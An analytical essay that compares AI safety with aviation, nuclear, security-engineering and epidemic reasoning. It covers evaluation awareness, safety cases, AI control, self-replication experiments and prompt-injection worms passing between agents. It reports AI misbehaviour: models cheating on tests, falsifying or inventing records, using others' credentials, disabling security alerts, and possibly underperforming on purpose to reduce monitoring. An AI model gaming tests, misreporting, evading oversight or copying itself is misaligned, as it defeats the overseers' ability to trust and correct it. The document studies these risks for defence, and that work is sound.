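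Buying the monitor from another company might lower b less than one would hope. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge whether records of AI conversations came from tests or from real use. In this part of the study, all the records came from real use, and each was produced by one of the same six models. All six judges rated the records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. This result concerns one narrow judgement, but models from rival companies shared the bias.

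Nuclear operators can estimate b from decades of records on similar pumps and generators, but AI safeguards have existed in their present form for only months. A developer could still give two monitors the same examples of known misbehaviour and count how often both miss an example, although this would not show how well they detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has collected.

OpenAI also uses models to look for gaps in containment, and a shared blind spot does less harm there. If no copy of a model can find a gap, no copy can escape through it. This holds only for models no more capable than the ones that searched, and only if those models searched as hard as they could.

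### What 3,000 clean tests can show

If a system fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. That bound still allows many failures in a heavily used product. If AI agents carried out a million tasks a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

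Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to fly for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with knowledge of why parts fail.

Even the modest bound from 3,000 tests holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use. For a jet engine, this mostly means reproducing the right temperatures, pressures and loads. Volkswagen deliberately made emissions tests unrepresentative by installing software in its diesel cars that detected a test and switched on the full pollution controls. In 2015 American regulators announced that some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Even a test that accurately reproduces real conditions can mislead if the product behaves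 differently when it is being tested.

People at Volkswagen wrote that software deliberately, but AI models have acquired a similar ability without anybody programming it. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use "evaluation awareness."

### How models came to recognise tests

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied how this developed in OpenAI's model o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In this stage, before any safety training, o3 practised tasks meant to improve its abilities. At various points they gave it alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of answers in which its written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 had never trained on such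 tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

Longer reasoning does not fully explain the rise, because in some tests the length hardly changed. As o3 recognised more tests, its rate of misbehaviour went up and down with no significant net change. Later training improved its behaviour in some cases. In one test, which checks whether a model will falsify a record to avoid a penalty, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

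A model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it has not recognised one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, a simple statistical classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it had noticed a test, and the prompts with the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely than others to produce such a sign.

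Li and colleagues showed 12 models a mixture of test records and real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored higher than that developer's older models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could also tell when they were being evaluated.

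Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI has similarly said its models get better at detecting evaluations with each generation. A test environment that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next. Jet engine tests don't have this problem, because an engine can't detect that it is being tested.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

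If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, only the tests it didn't recognise would provide evidence about its failure rate in real use. If it recognised a share r of the n tests, the bound on that rate would become 3/((1 − r)n). Recognising 80% of 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.1% to 0.5%, and recognising all of them would leave no bound.

A safety test can make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across. Infobae says the real situations came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to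 Infobae.

Wrong guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. Models that correctly inferred that the test was about warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, while those that thought it tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded 22.8% of the time. Because models that guess right may differ in other ways, Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose moved its results substantially in opposite directions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they tested only six models and could match tests to real situations only approximately.

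Other work also suggests that recognising a test has little effect by itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. But the LessWrong user peralice (2026) reported an exception in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, cheating fell from 57% to 53% of runs for Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and its author calls it very tentative.

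The distortion can therefore run either way, and its size depends on the model, the test and what the model infers about the test. An engineer who knew that a test stand always overstated an engine's performance by 10% could correct for it, but nobody has a comparable correction for AI models. Heidari and colleagues report that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* adds that Anthropic makes its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on internal records, but intends to keep other lines of argument.

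One way around the problem is to treat real use as the test. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between testing and real use. But this approach, like learning from accidents, provides the least information about the rare disasters that matter most.

### Listing what can go wrong

Testing can't establish that disasters are rare enough, so engineers also calculate how likely they are. In the early 1960s Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of smaller failures that could produce it. The chances of the causes roughly add when any one of them is enough to produce an event, and multiply when several must occur together.

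Suppose a reactor loses power for its cooling pumps only if the electricity grid fails and both backup generators fail to start. The grid fails once in ten years, and each generator fails 1% of the time. If the generators are independent, the reactor loses power once in 100,000 years. If a tenth of each generator's failures have a common cause that disables both, the reactor loses power about once in 9,250 years.

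Probabilistic risk assessment extends this to a whole plant. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, follow each through the safeguards that might stop it, and add up the chances of the sequences that end badly. The first full assessment of nuclear power, led by the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen for the US government and published in 1975, estimated about one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years, and accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had destroyed five cores. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Rasmussen studied two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Still, by 1978 critics had praised the method but complained that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

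The method works best when a system's parts have known functions and engineers have failure rates from many similar parts. Much of the equipment around an AI model, including servers, network barriers and alarms, fits this description fairly well. Engineers can draw a fault tree that shows which barriers would have to fail for an agent to reach the internet without permission.

The model itself is harder to analyze this way, because no parts list identifies which of its weights make it ask for permission. Engineers also lack a failure rate for the event at the bottom of the tree, in which the model attempts something harmful, because each new generation may do things that the previous one never did. One substitute is to search for failures. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to audit its models, and these audits have found models using other people's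 credentials to finish a task and inventing records without telling the user. Such searches find more failures, but they can't show how many remain undiscovered.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety researchers had doubts about such lists long before modern AI. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow added that extra safeguards can make matters worse by making the system more complicated.

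Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 27 programs, went further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argued that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, and treated safety as a matter of control. In her view, somebody or something has to keep the system within safe limits, and needs accurate information to do it. The probable cause of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 fits her approach. Its software apparently mistook the jolt of the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

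Infobae describes an accident of this kind at OpenAI. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent took this to cover security notifications too, so it turned off the alerts. No component was faulty, so a fault tree that listed "alarm hardware fails" and "server loses power" would not have included the accident.

AI has one advantage over nuclear power on Perrow's second condition, speed. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, which is why the loss of power at Fukushima was disastrous. A developer can stop a training run and lose only time and money. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour is short for a human organisation, but an agent can take many actions in that time. Stopping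 gets harder after release, when hospitals or factories may depend on the model to keep running.

### Safety cases

A safety case brings all this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to the paper, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965. The operator has to make the argument, and keeps the document up to date from the first design until the plant closes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) helped bring the idea to the developers of the most capable models.

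Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases have lost much of what made the original safety cases useful. They write that aircraft engines are safe because engineers reduced the hazards throughout their design, and that tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one step in the argument. AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because developers looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it. Feakins and colleagues would have safety cases also cover decisions about training, design and the organisation itself. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality after the decision has already been made.

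The criticism is fair, but part of the difference comes from a gap in knowledge. Engineers know how to design a turbine blade that resists cracking, whereas nobody yet knows how to train a model that reliably has the intended aims. AI developers therefore rely on testing more than an engine maker would have to.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved some way towards the older practice by proposing, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers be required to document the safety of any leading reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

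The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures. Developers would remove tasks that reward cheating, test the containment with the models in training, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They would also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further work. This last measure addresses evaluation awareness, but it needs a reliable way to measure it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training models directly against reasoning about being tested might only make that reasoning harder to detect.

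The procedure draws more on engineering tradition. Bu Shuqing describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders in research and safety then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert.

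The people who hold the vetoes all work for the company that wants the model, which limits the vetoes' independence, whereas in Britain a separate regulator decides whether a nuclear site may operate. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that they were slowing its releases.

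### The model as an untrusted insider

Someone might object that these comparisons use the wrong branch of engineering. Unlike pumps, thieves, spies and dishonest employees look for weaknesses in safeguards, and security engineers have dealt with them for centuries. Banks split up the authority to make large payments, and armies require two people to launch a nuclear weapon. AI researchers take this approach in work on "AI control", where they study whether safeguards would hold even if a model were working against its developers.

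Security engineers don't multiply failure rates in the usual way, because an intruder can keep trying until something gives. If an attempt gets past both safeguards once in 10,000 times, 10,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 63%. Alarms change the picture. If each attempt gets through with probability q, and each failed attempt triggers an alarm that ends the matter with probability d, the chance of ever succeeding is

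q/(q + d − qd).

With q at one in 10,000 and d at 5%, this comes to about 0.2%, however many attempts the intruder is willing to make. Catching and stopping a persistent intruder may therefore be worth more than adding another barrier. But this holds only if every kind of attempt can trigger the alarm. If the monitor cannot detect some kind of attempt, d is zero for that kind, and an intruder who keeps trying it will eventually succeed.

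Several facts that make this work for people also hold for AI. A company can give an agent access only to what its task requires, and can keep detailed records like those that let OpenAI reconstruct the Medicare breach. It can also test the same agent in a situation thousands of times before trusting it, which no employer can do with a job applicant, although these tests reveal less when the agent recognizes that it is being tested.

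Other facts that these regularities depend on may not hold for AI. The two-person rule relies on two people rarely having the same bad intention on the same day, but two copies of one model may respond to a situation in the same way, which is the case of b = 1 again. Employees also fear prison and disgrace, but nobody has shown that a comparable threat works on an AI agent.

Guards also need a fairly good idea of what an intruder can do. American nuclear plants must be able to repel the attackers described in a "design basis threat", which regulators revise from time to time. An AI developer would have to revise its equivalent with every model, and may learn of a new ability only after the model has used it.

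The plants' guards also practise against mock attackers who try hard to win. OpenAI's tests of its containment serve the same purpose, but they depend on the models performing as well as they can. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns a model could deliberately underperform on a test, perhaps to reduce the monitoring it faces. A developer whose models fail to break out therefore has to work out whether they were unable to or deliberately held back.

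## Does autonomous AI spread as pathogens and computer worms do?

A company can stop an ordinary intruder by closing the way in, but one that copies itself is harder to stop because it may have made other copies before anyone finds it. Pathogens spread by copying themselves, and so do computer worms, which are programs that pass from one machine to the next without anybody launching each copy. People who fear that an AI agent could escape its developer's control often expect it to spread the same way.

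Inferences from pathogens and computer worms to autonomous AI depend on self-propagation, the ability to make or trigger further copies of oneself without a human deciding on each one. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a mathematical theory of epidemics, which showed that much follows from self-propagation and a few other assumptions.

### When an outbreak grows

Suppose a worm can infect N computers and has infected I of them. At first, each infected computer infects b others per hour, and people clean up a share g of the infected computers per hour. Then

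dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI.

The factor 1 − I/N is the share of computers the worm has not yet reached, so growth slows as targets run out. Without the last term, the equation is the Bass model for a product that spreads only by word of mouth.

While targets are plentiful, an infection causes b others per hour. It lasts 1/g hours on average, so it causes an average of b/g new infections, which is called the reproduction number. If this number is 3, one infection leads to 3, then 9, then 27, and the outbreak eventually levels off with two thirds of the computers infected. If it is 0.8, a hundred infections lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak dies out.

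Protecting a share v of the hosts lowers b to b(1 − v), because that share of infection attempts fails. The outbreak shrinks once v exceeds 1 − g/b. That threshold is two thirds for a reproduction number (b/g) of 3, and about 93% for a reproduction number of 15, roughly that of measles. This model allows reinfection, but the threshold is the same in versions where recovered hosts stay immune.

The conclusions hold only where b and g stay roughly constant and every host is about equally likely to infect every other. Two worms from the early 2000s met these conditions well enough for researchers to check the model against real outbreaks.

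### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Each infected server tried to infect computers at randomly chosen internet addresses. The first version hardly spread because a programming mistake made all its copies try the same lists of addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers that day.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the model to the number of attempts per hour that reached one organisation's network. It assumed that infected servers stayed infected and found that b = 1.8 per hour matched the data reasonably well, which implies that infections doubled every 23 minutes (ln 2/1.8 hours). *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 37 minutes, which corresponds to a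 b of about 1.1 per hour. One estimate of b can therefore be about 60% higher than another, even for a well-documented worm.

Code Red stopped spreading at midnight by design and started again on 1 August, with b at about 0.7 per hour. Since the program was the same, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little under 40% of July's. If owners took a day on average to clean an infected server, g was 1/24 per hour and the reproduction number fell from 43 in July to 17 in August, which was still high enough for the worm to spread. Getting the number below 1 would have required protecting 98% of the servers that were vulnerable in July.

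Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread far faster. The worm was 376 bytes long, and an infected computer could send it in a single packet of data without waiting for a reply. In the first minute the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, so b was about 4.9 per minute. At that rate, Slammer would have reached 90% of some 75,000 vulnerable computers in under three minutes. It took up to ten minutes because the worm's own traffic clogged the network and lowered b.

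Microsoft had released a patch months before Slammer spread, but many owners had not installed it. Network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then it had long since infected almost every vulnerable machine. To keep the reproduction number below 1, defenders would have had to clean each infected computer within about 12 seconds on average. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

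The model fails when infected hosts favour some targets over others. Code Red II, an unrelated worm that exploited the same flaw in August 2001, aimed three eighths of its attempts at the roughly 65,000 addresses nearest its own, half at a wider neighbourhood, and only an eighth at the internet as a whole. Once one copy got past a company's firewall, it could spread very quickly inside. A single value of b can't describe an outbreak that spreads quickly through one network but barely reaches the next, and Staniford and colleagues found this kind of spread much harder to model.

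### Can an AI model copy itself?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the weights, the application code and the software needed to run them. To use the epidemic model, a forecaster would count the places running a copy as I and those that could run one as N. No published study appears to have measured b or g for AI outside a laboratory, so the evidence mostly concerns whether a model can make a copy at all.

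The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) uses a set of tests called RepliBench, each covering one skill that self-replication would need, such as buying computing from a cloud provider or passing a financial service's identity checks. On 11 of the 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and compute, the early stages of replication, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. The institute says the models are unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, and it saw no model try to do so without being prompted.

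An AI can be fairly good at each step of copying itself and still rarely make a complete copy. If copying took ten steps in a row and each succeeded 60% of the time, all ten would succeed about once in 165 tries. At 95% per step, all ten would succeed about 60% of the time. The chance of a complete copy can therefore stay near zero for years while the separate skills improve, and then rise quickly.

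In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told AI agents to break into a server with a planted weakness and set up a working AI model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026. These figures exclude attempts that the models refused, and the newest OpenAI model refused more than half. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an open-weight model.

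A smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of attempts on a single chip. In one run, after one initial instruction, it went through four machines on three continents in 2 hours 41 minutes. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, though each step exploited a different weakness.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. To reach the threshold of one successor, a copy that survived that long would have to attack about 3 suitable servers at a success rate of 33%, or about 17 at a rate of 6%. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, so it would have enough time. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough graphics chips. The experiment did not test this, because the agents already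 knew the address of their target.

Ten days may also be too generous. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, called the test environments "soft jelly" and said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new host would be very conspicuous. The larger Qwen model's files total about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer.

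### A worm with its own model

Researchers in Toronto and Cambridge tested how an AI-driven worm spreads through a whole network. Their prototype, described in Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), ran an open-weight model on the machines it had captured. Devices too weak to run the model sent their requests to those that could. In 15 seven-day trials on an isolated network with known weaknesses, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of 33 hosts.

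If growth followed the logistic curve and lasted all week, b was about 0.56 per day. The worm may have spread faster and then stalled, so this is closer to a lower bound than a best estimate. The table compares this worm with the earlier ones. The last column is 1/b, the longest average time an infected host could survive without the outbreak growing.

| Outbreak | New infections per host (b) | Doubling time | Average survival that stops growth |
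|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, first minute | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Code Red, July 2001 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Code Red, August 2001 | 0.7 per hour | 59 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Toronto prototype, test network | About 0.56 per day | 1.2 days | 1.8 days |

People could find and remove infections within 1.8 days, though many organisations now take longer. Real networks would probably slow an AI worm further. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, says real networks have inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools that a laboratory lacks. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before anyone releases a complete AI worm.

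Anthropic thinks smaller models will soon make such worms practical. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports on experiments that the company published on 12 October 2026. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The much larger GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests, with some security steps removed. Anthropic forecast that small models would complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

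It used a single network of hijacked devices, Kimwolf, to estimate how far such a worm could spread, and described the result as rough. An outside expert quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) found the research unsurprising but noted that nobody had independently verified it.

Other researchers rate the evidence as weak. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls autonomous replication "speculative". It considered two studies from 2025. One found that models could copy themselves when given access to the target, while the other, the original RepliBench paper, suggested that models still fell short of autonomous replication. Neither shows a model replicating repeatedly while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection. The Palisade and Toronto experiments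 did involve break-ins and repeated copying, but their targets lacked the defences that real companies have.

### Hosts that are scarce or for rent

A flu virus can infect nearly any human airway, and Code Red could infect any unpatched server of the right type. A large model is easy to copy, but each copy needs graphics chips that can run it, and Air and colleagues note that few servers on the internet have them. N, the number of available hosts, is therefore small for large models and grows as capable models get smaller.

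Pooling weak devices only partly relaxes this limit. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic ran a model of about 25 billion parameters across 15 cheap television boxes. Kimwolf had more than two million devices at its peak. If every copy needed 15 devices, a network that size could hold at most about 130,000 copies. ETV Bharat reports that each copy would take days to make the next.

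An AI agent might also rent its hosts, which no pathogen can do. Its spread would then depend on income instead of vulnerable machines. Suppose a copy earns $3 an hour from customers and pays $2 an hour for its server. It gains $24 a day and can afford a $48 deposit on a second server after two days, so b is one half per day. If copies earn less than $2 an hour, they can't cover their rent, and the population dies out even if nobody tries to stop it. More copies offering the same service would also push down its price, so growth would slow long before the world ran out of servers.

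Companies that rent out servers can cut off their customers. TechRadar reports that Anthropic raised a third possibility, in which an agent steals people's accounts with commercial AI providers instead of running its own model. Such an agent could spread without copying any weights, but the provider could shut off all its copies at once. The worry that an AI worm would have no central off switch therefore applies mainly to models running on machines that attackers own or have hijacked.

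### When the rate of spread can change

Older worms had fixed methods, so patching a computer protected it permanently from that worm. An AI agent can try another method when one fails. The Toronto prototype read published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. When a faulty check crashed its copies on some machines, the parent copy found the check, removed it and tried again.

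This makes it harder to protect a given share of the hosts. Suppose that a worm can use any of 20 flaws, and that owners have fixed each flaw on 95% of hosts, independently of the others. Only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the hosts are then protected against all 20. Stopping a worm with a reproduction number of 3 requires protecting two thirds of the hosts, so owners would have to fix each flaw on 98% of them. Pathogens also change, as flu does every year, but their changes arise by chance, and selection usually takes months to spread the useful ones.

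An adaptive worm could also spread more slowly to avoid detection. Suppose each copy of a fast version infects 0.4 new hosts a day and defenders remove half the copies a day. Its reproduction number is 0.8, so it dies out. A slower version that infects 0.2 hosts a day but loses only a tenth of its copies has a reproduction number of 2. TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks this trade-off favours defenders, because copying files of several gigabytes leaves visible traces however slowly it happens. But Staniford and colleagues warned as early as 2002 that a slow-spreading worm hidden in normal traffic could quietly reach ten million computers.

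Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so a defence that stops one copy may stop them all, just as a single coding mistake limited the spread of every copy of Code Red's first version.

### Instructions that pass between agents

The epidemic model suits a different kind of AI worm better. An agent that reads email, web pages or messages from other agents may follow instructions hidden in them. If the instructions include an order to pass them on, they can spread from agent to agent without any model's weights being copied. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II, an experiment named after a 1988 internet worm, with first showing that such spread was possible. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) explains that Morris II planted text in an email, and each AI assistant that later retrieved the email leaked data and forwarded the text. A second experiment, Prompt Infection,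 passed instructions directly between agents in one system.

The quantities in the model have clear meanings here. The hosts are agents already running on somebody else's chips, the payload is a few lines of text, too short to be noticed by size, and removal means deleting that text from an agent's messages and memory. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects reproduction numbers from 2.0 to 4.2, depending on the agents' underlying model, for a network where each agent has five equally active contacts.

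Assuming that all agents have the same number of contacts can make an outbreak that could grow look like one that will die out. Suppose that in a system of 100 agents, 90 each exchange messages with 2 others and 10 each exchange messages with 30, and that an instruction passes along each contact with a probability of 10%. Using the average of 4.8 contacts gives a reproduction number of 0.48, at which the outbreak should die out. But the instruction mostly reaches the well-connected agents, because more contacts lead to them. An agent reached this way has 18.5 other contacts on average, so the reproduction number is about 1.85 and the outbreak can grow. Protecting the 10 best-connected agents would limit the spread far more than protecting 10 at random.

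Agents are also susceptible for a different reason than an unpatched server is. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that these worms exploit the ability to follow instructions, which makes agents useful, "so no patch removes the vulnerability". Developers can still make agents less likely to obey text from strangers, which lowers b, but not to zero. The paper's proposed remedies include treating messages from other agents as data and limiting how many agents each one can contact. If an agent obeys and forwards an instruction 40% of the time, five contacts give a reproduction number of 2, and two contacts give 0.8. The instructions may also change as they spread, because an agent can reword what it passes on. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore covers mutation alongside contagion and recovery.

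### Which defences carry over

The threshold also applies to both kinds of AI worm, because it follows from self-propagation and removal, whatever the host is. Defenders can end the spread without stopping every copy, as long as each copy leads to fewer than one more on average. For models that copy themselves, defenders can make break-ins less likely to succeed, reduce the supply of suitable machines, limit the money available to rent them, and shorten the time that copies survive. These reductions multiply, so halving both b and the average survival time cuts the reproduction number to a quarter.

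Early removal also applies to AI worms, and it is more feasible against a slow one than it was against Slammer. If a worm spread at the prototype's rate of 0.56 new hosts per infected host per day, a defender who acted after two days would face about 3 infected machines, and one who acted after ten days about 270. The smallpox campaign also relied on speed. From the late 1960s, health workers in West Africa looked for new cases and vaccinated the people around them. This stopped outbreaks without the need to vaccinate everybody.

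The protection from a diversity of hosts carries over less well to AI. Code Red II infected computers running Windows 2000 but only crashed those running Windows NT, so a mixture of systems slowed its spread. Anthropic found that a model with only 9 billion parameters could get itself running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware it tried, according to TechRadar. Different hardware would therefore do little to stop an adaptive model. Diversity might help more against instruction worms if text that works on one company's model tends to fail on another's, but the lowest figure in the *AgentWorm* projection is still above 1.

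Vaccinating against one strain, or patching one flaw, is the defense that transfers worst to autonomous AI. Forecasters also can't take b from Code Red or Kimwolf, because it depends on how good the model is, which hardware it needs and how much stealth it uses. Detection transfers better because it doesn't require knowing which flaw the attacker used. A self-copying model moves very large files and keeps graphics chips busy, and both should stand out on most office networks. They would stand out least at AI companies and cloud providers, which have the most suitable hosts and move such files every day.

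## Which analogies assume that a technology acts only when someone uses it?

Once the Code Red worm was loose, nobody decided which computer it would infect next. Electric motors did nothing comparable, and many people who compare AI with electricity, engines or ordinary software take it for granted that AI won't either. They rely on the passive-artifact assumption, the premise that a technology has effects only through people's decisions to use it and does not respond to attempts to control it. The assumption combines four claims:

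1. The technology's effects pass through a human decision to use it.
2. It doesn't respond to countermeasures.
3. When people stop using it, its effects stop.
4. Its behaviour in a test shows how it will behave in use.

An argument can depend on one of these claims without the others. The expectation that AI will change the economy only as fast as firms reorganise depends on the first, because motors had little effect on a factory whose owner never bought any. Engineers who wrote boiler codes relied on the second. Steam behaved the same after an inspector's visit as before it, so a plate that was thick enough stayed thick enough until it corroded. A carmaker that recalls a faulty model relies on the third, and a regulator that approves a car after a crash test relies on the fourth. Some arguments depend on none of them, such as those based on the fact that a model's weights cost almost nothing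 to copy or that they need chips to run on, because these facts hold whatever the model does.

### Older technologies against the four claims

| | Effects need a decision to use it | Doesn't respond to countermeasures | Effects stop when use stops | Tests show behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Yes, apart from accidents | Yes | Yes, almost at once | Mostly |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes, apart from accidents | Yes | No | In normal operation, less so in accidents |
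| Internet | Mostly | Partly, since traffic reroutes around blocked links | Only partly, since copies remain | For the parts, not the whole |
| Pathogens | No | No | No | Partly |
| Computer worms | Only the release does | Yes, if the program is fixed | No | Mostly, though some malware detects tests |

The third claim is false for reactors because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, as it did at Fukushima. This heat is about 6% of full power just afterwards and about 0.5% one day later. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts at first and 15 the next day.

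The second claim does not hold for bacteria. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to more than half in 1948. Penicillin killed the susceptible strains and left the resistant ones to multiply, which required no planning by the bacteria.

Even the fourth claim has older exceptions. The WannaCry worm of 2017 checked whether a meaningless web address existed, and shut itself down if it did. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address and stopped most of the outbreak. He suspected that the worm's creators had added the check to keep it inactive inside the systems researchers use to study malware, some of which answer every request and so make any address appear to exist.

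AI agents are therefore not the first exception to the assumption that a technology acts only when someone uses it. But electricity fits that assumption better than anything else in the table, so people who reason from electricity are the most likely to make it without noticing.

### Neutral tools and their critics

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether tools are neutral. On one common view they are, because a hammer can be used to build a house or break a window, and the credit or blame belongs to whoever swings it. The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended a version of this view, in which only people, not artifacts, have values.

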